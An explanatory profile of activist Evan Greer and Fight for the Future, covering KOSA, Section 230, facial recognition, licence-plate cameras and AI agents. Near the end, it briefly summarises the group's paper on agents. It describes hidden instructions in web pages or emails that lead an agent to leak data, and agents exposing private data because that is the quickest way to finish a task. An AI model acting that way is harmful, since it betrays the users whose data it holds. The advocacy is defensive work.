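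The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, would enforce the duty, so its leaders would help decide what counts as harmful. Fight for the Future warned in *Incoming FTC chair Andrew Ferguson wants to throw trans people under the bus* (2024) that platforms would remove content that the Trump administration might target. For example, an official could claim that posts about gender transition make children depressed, and a cautious platform might hide them before anyone sued. Platforms could also hide information about abortion, since opponents of abortion say that the procedure damages mental health.

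Before the 2024 election, Greer warned about a Trump-run FTC and told Reason that senators only wanted to say they were protecting children. NBC News reported that in November 2024 she confronted Representative Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican who proposed that month to bar transgender women from women's toilets in the Capitol.

Blackburn gave the group some reason for its fears. In 2023, while discussing her priorities, which included KOSA, she spoke about protecting children from "the transgender" in American culture. Her aide denied that the bill would target transgender people. Senator Edward Markey, a Democrat, shared the group's concern after the committee vote in August 2026, saying in his office's *Markey Statement on Commerce Committee Markup of KOSA* (2026) that the FTC was already "viciously targeting trans kids".

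The sponsors have changed the bill to answer these objections. They took enforcement of the duty of care away from state attorneys general, and the text introduced in 2025 bars the government from enforcing that duty based on the viewpoint of users' speech. In 2024 several LGBTQ organisations, including GLAAD, dropped their opposition. These changes would help a platform willing to fight in court, but Greer worries about platforms that would rather avoid litigation.

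### Would it lead to age verification?

KOSA's text disclaims any requirement for age verification, which means checking a user's age before giving access to a site, often by identity document or face scan. Greer's group expects such checks anyway. Joe Mullin of the EFF explains why in his analysis of the House version, *The KIDS Act Would Require Age Checks To Get Online* (2026).

Under that version, the duties apply when a service "knows or should have known" that a user is under 17. A service that believes a 15-year-old who claims to be 30 may later have to defend that decision in court. To protect itself, it needs to check the ages of all its users, including adults. Services might ask for passports or driving licences, scan faces, or guess ages from people's activity. Mullin notes that age-estimation systems make more mistakes with people of colour, disabled people, and trans and non-binary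 people.

Identity documents can also be exposed. Shoshana Weissmann of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, pointed out in Reason that a company that checks identities for large technology firms had left people's documents accessible for more than a year.

Large platforms would probably respond as Mullin expects, but a service could give every user the protective settings and avoid sorting people by age for that purpose. It would still need to know which accounts belonged to children to offer their parents controls.

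### The campaign in 2025, and the bills since

Fight for the Future says that in 2025 it gathered more than two thousand signatures from LGBTQ activists, artists and creators on an open letter against KOSA and similar bills. Nearly a hundred organisations joined another letter, against online ID checks. When members of Congress put forward 19 online-safety bills together, the group says it prompted thousands of calls to their offices. It also started Queers Against Censorship, a campaign aimed at state politics, whose Massachusetts members held a karaoke night to urge lawmakers to oppose KOSA. The group counted 19,767 calls across all its campaigns that year, about a fifth of the number organisers claimed for the SOPA blackout.

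In December 2025, five Republican and five Democratic U.S. senators introduced the *Sunset Section 230 Act* (2025), which would repeal Section 230 two years after becoming law. In Fight for the Future's response, *With 230 repeal bill, Dems target 2026 as year online protest organizing* (2025), Holland accused Democrats of "bald-faced betrayal" and predicted that platforms would purge the accounts of protest groups such as Indivisible and No Kings.

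In its introduction to Holland's statement, the group also wrote that the bill would end Section 230 by the end of 2026. That was wrong for the Senate bill, though a separate House bill had that date, according to California Insider's *Lawmakers, parents push to make suing tech firms easier*. The predicted purge is plausible for some posts, but Holland offered no evidence that platforms would remove whole protest movements.

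KOSA has moved further, with the House voting 267–117 on 29 June 2026 for the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act, which includes a version of KOSA without the duty of care. That version would instead require "reasonable policies" on harms such as violent threats, sexual exploitation and drug sales (Roll Call, *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage*, 2026). Mullin fears that even these policies would lead platforms to remove lawful posts, such as a teenager's request for advice about a friend who drinks too much.

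The Senate Commerce Committee approved the Senate's version of KOSA, which includes a duty of care, by voice vote on 5 August, according to the committee's announcement, *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*. The Senate had passed an earlier version 91–3 in 2024, but the House never voted on it.

By early December 2026 neither KOSA nor the KIDS Act appeared to have become law, and the House and Senate still disagreed over the duty of care. Both bills and the repeal bill will lapse if they do not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. The Senate committee had taken no action on the repeal bill by June, according to Quiver Quantitative's *S. 3546*.

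### The case for holding platforms responsible

Parents whose children died have pressed hardest for KOSA, and some held up their children's photographs at the August vote. Senator Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, spoke of young people in Washington state who died of fentanyl poisoning after buying pills from dealers on Snapchat. The parents do not accept that a platform merely carries other people's messages, because it also chooses how strangers can reach a child and profits from the time children spend on it.

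Some evidence of harm comes from inside the companies. In 2021, Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, leaked documents that included research in which about a third of teenage girls with body-image problems said Instagram made them feel worse. These self-reports do not prove that Instagram caused the harm, but they gave the company a reason to investigate its design.

The sponsors of repeal also object to the incentives that immunity creates. Senator Dick Durbin said in his office's *Durbin, Graham Introduce Bill To Sunset Section 230 Immunity For Tech Companies* (2025) that technology companies consistently put profit ahead of people. Greer is right that liability can make companies delete lawful speech. But immunity can also make them careless, because a company that earns money from a risky feature has less reason to spend money making it safer when victims bear the harm.

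Congress could also let some victims sue without repealing Section 230. Medill News Service describes one such bill, the Stop CSAM Act, which Durbin drafted with Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri. The bill would let victims sue platforms that knowingly host child sexual abuse material, but would not help parents whose child bought pills from a dealer on an app.

Greer would rather see a strong federal privacy law and enforcement of antitrust law. Recommendation systems and targeted advertising rely on personal data, so limits on collecting and using it would weaken them without requiring platforms to judge anyone's speech. Stronger competition would make it easier for people to leave a platform that treated them badly.

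This would not address much of the parents' complaint. A drug dealer can message a teenager without the platform's advertising data, and endless scrolling works without a detailed profile. A smaller rival might be no safer than Facebook. A privacy law by itself also would not compensate a family for harm that came from another user's post.

Riverfront Times' *Section 230 Reform Centers AI, Censorship, Children’s Safety* describes a compromise suggested by Nadine Farid Johnson of the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University. Platforms would keep their immunity only if they met new rules on privacy, transparency and interoperability (the ability of rival services to connect with theirs). Greer would get some of the privacy rules she wants, but Section 230's protection would become conditional, as Zuckerberg proposed in 2021.

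## What has Greer argued about surveillance and AI, and where?

Greer has argued in print for about a decade that whoever collects data about people eventually loses control over who uses it. She therefore usually proposes stopping the collection. This view is also why she prefers privacy law to platform liability.

Greer introduces the op-eds on her website as "stuff to say that doesn't quite fit into a song". In the Boston Globe, she opposed letting the city's police buy new surveillance tools. In Vice, she and Victoria Ruiz of the punk band Downtown Boys told readers who cared about LGBTQ lives to oppose the FBI's position on iPhone encryption. She wrote in the Guardian about the whistleblower Chelsea Manning in 2017 and about Mark Zuckerberg in 2019. In 2020, she criticized Facebook's algorithms in Wired and facial recognition in schools for NBC News.

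### A surveillance system for the next president

Just after Donald Trump won the 2016 election, Greer appealed to President Obama in Time to dismantle mass surveillance before Trump took office. Fortune also ran the article, as *Why President Obama Should Shut Down NSA’s Mass Spying* (2016). She argued that surveillance powers outlast the intentions of the people who create them. Obama's administration had expanded programmes that ran in secret with little oversight, and she warned that Trump could now turn them on Muslims, immigrants, dissidents and journalists, and that promises of restraint would not bind him. She wrote that Obama should declassify the programmes, destroy the databases and "bulldoze the data centers, computers and all, if he has to". She also asked him to release Manning and to pardon Edward Snowden, who had exposed much of the NSA's surveillance.

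Techdirt's *Stopping Turnkey Tyranny* (2016), an otherwise admiring reply, argued that Obama should have limited the NSA years earlier and could now do little to restrain his successor. The New Republic's *Donald Trump Will Have His Eye on You* includes a partial answer from Greer's group, that Trump would have to rebuild the surveillance equipment from scratch if Obama demolished it. Rebuilding would have taken time and money, but Congress had authorised some of the surveillance and would probably have paid for the work.

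Greer also wrote, incorrectly, that experts agreed mass surveillance did not stop violent attacks. In 2014 a federal privacy watchdog found that the NSA's bulk collection of phone records had made no concrete difference in any terrorism investigation, but it judged another large programme, aimed at foreigners abroad, to be valuable.

Days before he left office, Obama met one of Greer's demands by commuting Manning's 35-year sentence, and Manning was released in May 2017 (Common Dreams, 2017).

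In February 2019 Greer made a similar argument about the Mexican border, this time against Democrats, who were offering Trump a "smart wall" of drones, sensors and scanners instead of a physical one. Her Washington Post article, which the Star Tribune also ran as *High-tech border security would be worse than a wall* (2019), warned that such equipment gets used beyond the border. Police had used an aerial system designed for the war in Iraq to watch Baltimore. The border agency already lent its drones to other police forces, and could keep the drones' footage indefinitely.

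She objected in particular to $250 million for the office that handles travellers' biometric data, such as face scans and fingerprints. The biometric programme began in 2004 with foreign citizens and later collected and kept data on Americans too, which is good evidence for her worry that surveillance spreads. Her other main objection was that a smart wall would push migrants onto more remote and deadly routes, but this applies just as much to a concrete wall.

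### How a face match works

Greer's best-developed argument is about facial recognition. A typical system works like this:

1. The software finds a face in a picture, then rotates and resizes it to a standard position.
2. A neural network turns the face into a template, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers. Its developers have trained it so that two photographs of the same person produce similar lists.
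3. The software compares the new template with stored ones and gives each pair a similarity score.
4. If a score is above a threshold that the operator has chosen, the software reports a match.

Facial recognition has far more chances for error when a camera compares every face in a passing crowd with everyone on a watch list than when a phone makes a single comparison with its owner's template to unlock.

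Suppose a festival scans 50,000 people against a list of 1,000, and the software wrongly matches two different people once in 100,000 comparisons. It makes 50 million comparisons, so it produces about 500 false matches. If ten people on the list turn up and the software identifies all ten, about 98 per cent of its alerts are wrong. The operator can reduce false matches by raising the match threshold, but the software will then miss more of the people on the list. Poor light, odd angles and old photographs make both kinds of error more likely.

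In 2019 the US standards agency, NIST, tested 189 facial recognition algorithms and found that many falsely matched Black and Asian faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces. Some of the most accurate algorithms showed little difference.

In an early 2020 MTV op-ed, *How Facial Recognition Technology Could Change College Campuses Completely*, Greer and the philosopher Evan Selinger imagined armed police surrounding a student because facial recognition software had confused her with someone on a watch list, or a dormitory door failing to recognise her in the rain. They said government studies showed that the software was biased by race and gender, and that transgender students were also much more likely to suffer from its errors. NIST's study supports the claim of racial bias, but it did not test transgender people as a group.

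### Why she wants a ban

Greer and Selinger think a system that worked perfectly "will be even more dangerous", so they reject the solution of testing the software and allowing only accurate systems. A university could then follow every student everywhere, and students would think twice about going to a protest or a meeting on a controversial subject. In the festival example, software a hundred times as accurate would produce only about five false matches, but it could log the movements of all 50,000 people much more reliably.

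Greer's argument also applies to warrants. Police would need a court's permission for particular searches of a database of faces, but the database would still exist. Hackers could steal it, a stalker on the staff could misuse it, or a new government could change the rules. People can't change their faces as they can a stolen password. Greer and Selinger also say that an organisation can easily add new functions to cameras it already has, so even a harmless use, such as speeding up a queue, makes other uses easier to introduce.

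Greer and Tom Morello, the guitarist of Rage Against the Machine, made the political argument against facial recognition in a BuzzFeed News op-ed in October 2019. They wrote that most uses of the technology were still experiments, and that companies were watching how much the public would accept. They called companies' requests for regulation "a trap intended to assuage public fears while hastening adoption" and argued for a ban before people got used to the technology. They also compared facial recognition to nuclear weapons as a threat to humanity, a much stronger claim than any other in the article.

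Parsons made the opposing case in an opinion piece for The Hill. A policy coordinator at the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that drafts model state laws, she objected to a proposed blanket ban in New York's schools. She distinguished between unlocking a door and watching a crowd. A face or fingerprint that opens a door works as a unique password, she argued, and a ban would also stop new uses that might keep pupils safe. She called the system in Lockport, a New York school district that had begun scanning faces, an extreme case.

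Regulators can write rules that reflect this difference. They could allow a phone to store its owner's template as long as the phone never sends it anywhere, and forbid live scanning of crowds. They could let police search for a murder suspect if a judge approves, publish error rates, and require other evidence before an arrest. A total ban would prevent those searches, some of which would identify dangerous people.

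Greer's argument is strongest against live scanning in public places, where people can't refuse and a mistake can bring armed police. It is much weaker against a phone lock, which creates no central database. For police searches, its strength depends on how much one trusts the police and the courts to follow the rules, and Greer trusts them very little.

In August 2020, Greer called on lawmakers to ban facial recognition in schools and its use by police and companies, according to Common Dreams' *Privacy Advocates Demand Ban on Facial Recognition in Schools* (2020). New York State later banned it in schools after a report by the state's technology office, according to University of Michigan STPP's *Facial Recognition in Schools*.

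### The festival campaign

Fight for the Future had tested this approach on the music business a few months before the MTV article. It targeted an investment in the start-up Blink Identity by Ticketmaster, the ticket seller owned by the concert promoter Live Nation. Blink Identity was run by former defence contractors who had helped build the US military's face-recognition system in Afghanistan. Its technology was meant to match fans' faces to their tickets as they walked in.

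The campaign began on 10 September 2019 with supporters including Morello, the singer Amanda Palmer and the electronic duo Thievery Corporation, according to Fight for the Future's *Musicians and fans call for ban on facial recognition at festivals* (2019). Two weeks later the group published a scorecard, *Facial recognition at music festivals* (2019), which listed Bonnaroo, Austin City Limits, Electric Forest and Shambhala among the festivals that had said they had no plans to scan fans. Supporters pressed the other festivals through petitions, social media and a boycott of festival sponsors.

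On 23 October, Fight for the Future declared victory in *‘Facial recognition at festivals is dead’* (2019). More than 40 festivals, including Coachella and South by Southwest, had said they had no plans to use the technology. Greer and Morello wrote that artists and fans had "killed the idea" at US festivals, and called this the first major blow to commercial facial recognition in the country.

There is little sign that any of the 40 festivals were about to use facial recognition. Fortune (2019) confirmed that Greer led the campaign, but also reported that Ticketmaster had not deployed its system. Saying "no plans" is also weaker than a promise, since a festival can make plans later.

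Facial recognition at concerts was a real enough threat, though. At a 2018 Taylor Swift concert in California, security reportedly used a hidden camera to compare fans' faces with pictures of known stalkers. Ticketmaster had invested in the technology, and Greer and Morello say it distanced itself from Blink Identity under pressure. The campaign probably made an embarrassing product harder to sell early on, when a company could still drop it at little expense.

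Biometric ticketing then returned in the form of Amazon's palm scanners. In November 2021, artists and rights groups asked Red Rocks, an open-air venue in Colorado, and the companies AXS and AEG to end their contracts for the scanners. Their letter, which the Consumer Federation of America (2021) published, cited the festivals' earlier statements as a precedent.

The group used the same method on universities, and more than 50, including Harvard and MIT, said they had no plans to use facial recognition. The most impressive result was at the University of California, Los Angeles, which had planned to use it but dropped the plan in February 2020 after students protested.

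### Songs for Manning and against Spotify

Greer's contacts among musicians also helped the campaign for Chelsea Manning, a former army intelligence analyst held in a men's military prison for giving secret documents to WikiLeaks. Greer got to know Manning by phone through her work at Fight for the Future. The day before Manning's release, Common Dreams (2017) published an essay in which Greer described protests at the Pentagon and the prison, and petitions with hundreds of thousands of signatures. When officials threatened Manning with solitary confinement, supporters flooded them with calls.

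Greer believed Manning would not have survived without this support. She argued that the government had wanted to make Manning disappear, and that public attention gave Manning some protection. A benefit album, *Hugs for Chelsea*, came out around the time of Manning's release and raised money for her life after prison.

Greer took up some of the same subjects in her own records. She released *She/Her/They/Them* on Don Giovanni Records in 2019 and launched it in Boston at Break the Chains, a queer dance party that WGBH (2019) counted among her significant contributions to the city. Her next album, *Spotify is Surveillance* (2021), includes the song "Surveillance Capitalism." She released the song's video as part of a campaign against a Spotify patent, according to WGBH's *Evan Greer (she/they)*.

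The patent, which Spotify obtained in January 2021, described software that would listen to a user's voice and the sounds around it, estimate the person's mood, sex, age and accent and whether they were alone, and recommend music to suit. Rights groups and more than 180 musicians and organisations objected that this would be intrusive and open to manipulation. Spotify replied that it had never used the technology in its products and had no plans to. The protesters rightly considered "no plans" inadequate and wanted a public promise never to use, license or sell the technology. Greer's group, however, had accepted the same words from the festivals as a victory.

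Greer still put the album on Spotify, as Mason noted. In late 2025 her group went further and asked musicians and listeners to leave the service, using Spotify Whacked, a parody of the company's yearly listening summaries. The group objected to Spotify's low payments to artists, its recruitment adverts for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal deportation agency, and its former chief executive's investments in military drones.

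The album *AMAB/ACAB*, from September 2025, is less tied to any campaign. Its title combines "assigned male at birth" with "all cops are bastards", an old punk slogan. Greer wrote the songs before Trump's second election, and told Mason that the album was "less of a call to action" than some of her earlier ones. She still uses short songs to teach activists digital security.

### Doorbells and number plates

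The group's recent surveillance campaigns have concentrated on Amazon's doorbell-camera business, Ring, and on Flock Safety, which sells licence-plate readers. These cameras record passing vehicles and make their plates, times and places searchable. *A Flock of Problems with Mass Surveillance* (De Dora and Villegas Bravo, 2026) counts more than 120,000 Flock cameras in 49 states and explains clearly how the system works, though De Dora and Villegas Bravo work for digital-rights groups that oppose it.

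Each camera photographs a car, and software records its make, model, colour and features such as bumper stickers. Police can search by plate or by a description such as "red pick up truck". They can also upload a list of wanted plates and get an alert whenever one passes. Flock keeps the data for seven days by default, but police can export it and keep it longer. Each customer decides whether to share its data, so a town's police can share their records with other forces or a federal agency without telling residents.

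Police say the cameras have helped them find stolen cars, abducted children and violent suspects. Those benefits are real, and a single match can settle a case quickly. But the system records everyone's cars to find one, and misread plates can lead officers to stop the wrong driver.

Fight for the Future wants a national ban on licence-plate scanners. It began a national campaign against Flock in 2025 and has helped local groups in cities such as Oakland. More than 130 cities had ended their contracts with Flock by September 2026, according to De Dora and Villegas Bravo. Fight for the Future can claim only part of the credit, because residents and councillors had to do most of the work in each city, and the American Civil Liberties Union runs its own campaign, "Get The Flock Out". The leader of that campaign spoke at a Senate hearing on Flock in September 2026 (Marlow (2026), in *Statement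 of Chad A. Marlow*).

Ring and Flock announced a partnership in October 2025, as Techdirt's *Ring, Flock Safety Join Forces To Expand Law Enforcement Surveillance Networks* (2025) reported. It would have let police who used Flock's software ask Ring owners for footage. Fight for the Future responded with "No Ring for ICE", a Halloween action in which it urged people to switch off their doorbells and hand out warnings to neighbours. The group wrote that the deal would make "every doorbell and porch a tool of ICE surveillance". That was an exaggeration because owners could have refused the requests, but police could have passed any footage they received to ICE.

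In February 2026, Ring ran a Super Bowl advert for Search Party, a feature that uses AI to look for lost dogs through a neighbourhood's cameras. Many viewers immediately saw that it might also be used to look for people. Within days, Ring and Flock cancelled their planned partnership. Ring said only that the work would have taken more time and resources than it expected.

The timing suggests that Ring's own advert was the main reason the deal ended, since the deal had lasted more than three months after the Halloween action. Fight for the Future's own *Ring = ICE* lists the outcry over the advert as a cause. The group and others had spent those months linking Ring with Flock and ICE, which probably helped turn unease about a lost-dog advert into anger about the deal.

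In December 2025, two months before the advert, Ring began rolling out Familiar Faces, which recognises people who come to the door. Ring now faces a lawsuit alleging that it collects visitors' face data without their consent (Hale (2026), in *Ring has been collecting visitor's facial biometrics without consent*). But in autumn 2026 it began encrypting all footage so that, after 24 hours, only the camera's owner holds the key. The group called this a victory for everyone who had campaigned against Ring. Police could still seek footage from Ring during the first 24 hours, or ask the owner for it at any time.

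### AI agents and the danger of AI

In March 2026 the group extended its privacy work to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a person's computer or accounts. Its AI Snitches letter asked OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and others to build agents with privacy at least as strong as end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and recipients read a message.

Encryption protects a message as it travels between phones, but the recipient's phone has to decrypt it to display it. An AI agent that can see the screen can then read the message and send a copy to its maker's servers, where hackers might steal it or a court might order the company to hand it over. In a Signal group of fifty people who warn each other about ICE raids, one member's agent could expose all fifty, and the others might never know it was there.

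Fight for the Future (2026) claims in a release that most AI agents read and save everything on the screen. This is too broad, because many work only in a browser or with files and accounts that the user connects. The danger is real wherever an agent can read private messages. The public statements came from Lia Holland, the group's campaigns and communications director, not from Greer.

A working paper followed on 31 March. Fight for the Future's summary (2026) describes two risks besides data collection. Attackers can hide instructions in a web page or an email, and an agent that reads them may follow them and leak information it has access to. An agent may also give away private data without an attack, because that is the quickest way to finish its task. The group's plans for 2026 also included AI in healthcare. It wanted to work with patients, nurses and doctors against hospitals that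 let biased software influence life-or-death decisions or replaced nurses to save money.

Greer spoke about AI as a whole on 14 September 2026, after the heads of leading AI companies had called for a slowdown. In Fight for the Future's *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), she said the public should believe these "self-interested billionaires" when they warned that their technology was dangerous, but should not let them write the rules. She wanted Congress to pass strict regulation, with advice from independent experts and the people most affected. She said unregulated AI was "an existential threat to human rights and liberty, if not humanity itself", whether people used it to kill each other or swarms of AI agents did the harm.

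She did not explain how AI might threaten humanity, and most of the statement is about who should make policy. She still distrusts companies that ask for regulation, which she called a trap in 2019. But she now asks for AI regulation herself, whereas she wanted a ban on facial recognition.

Greer wants rules that prevent future harm without undermining open-source models or entrenching the largest companies, and these conditions may also be hard to combine. Once a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, it can't recall the copies, and others can remove the safeguards. A law strict enough to stop a dangerous model from spreading would have to restrict the release of at least some open models, and Greer has not said which ones it should restrict.
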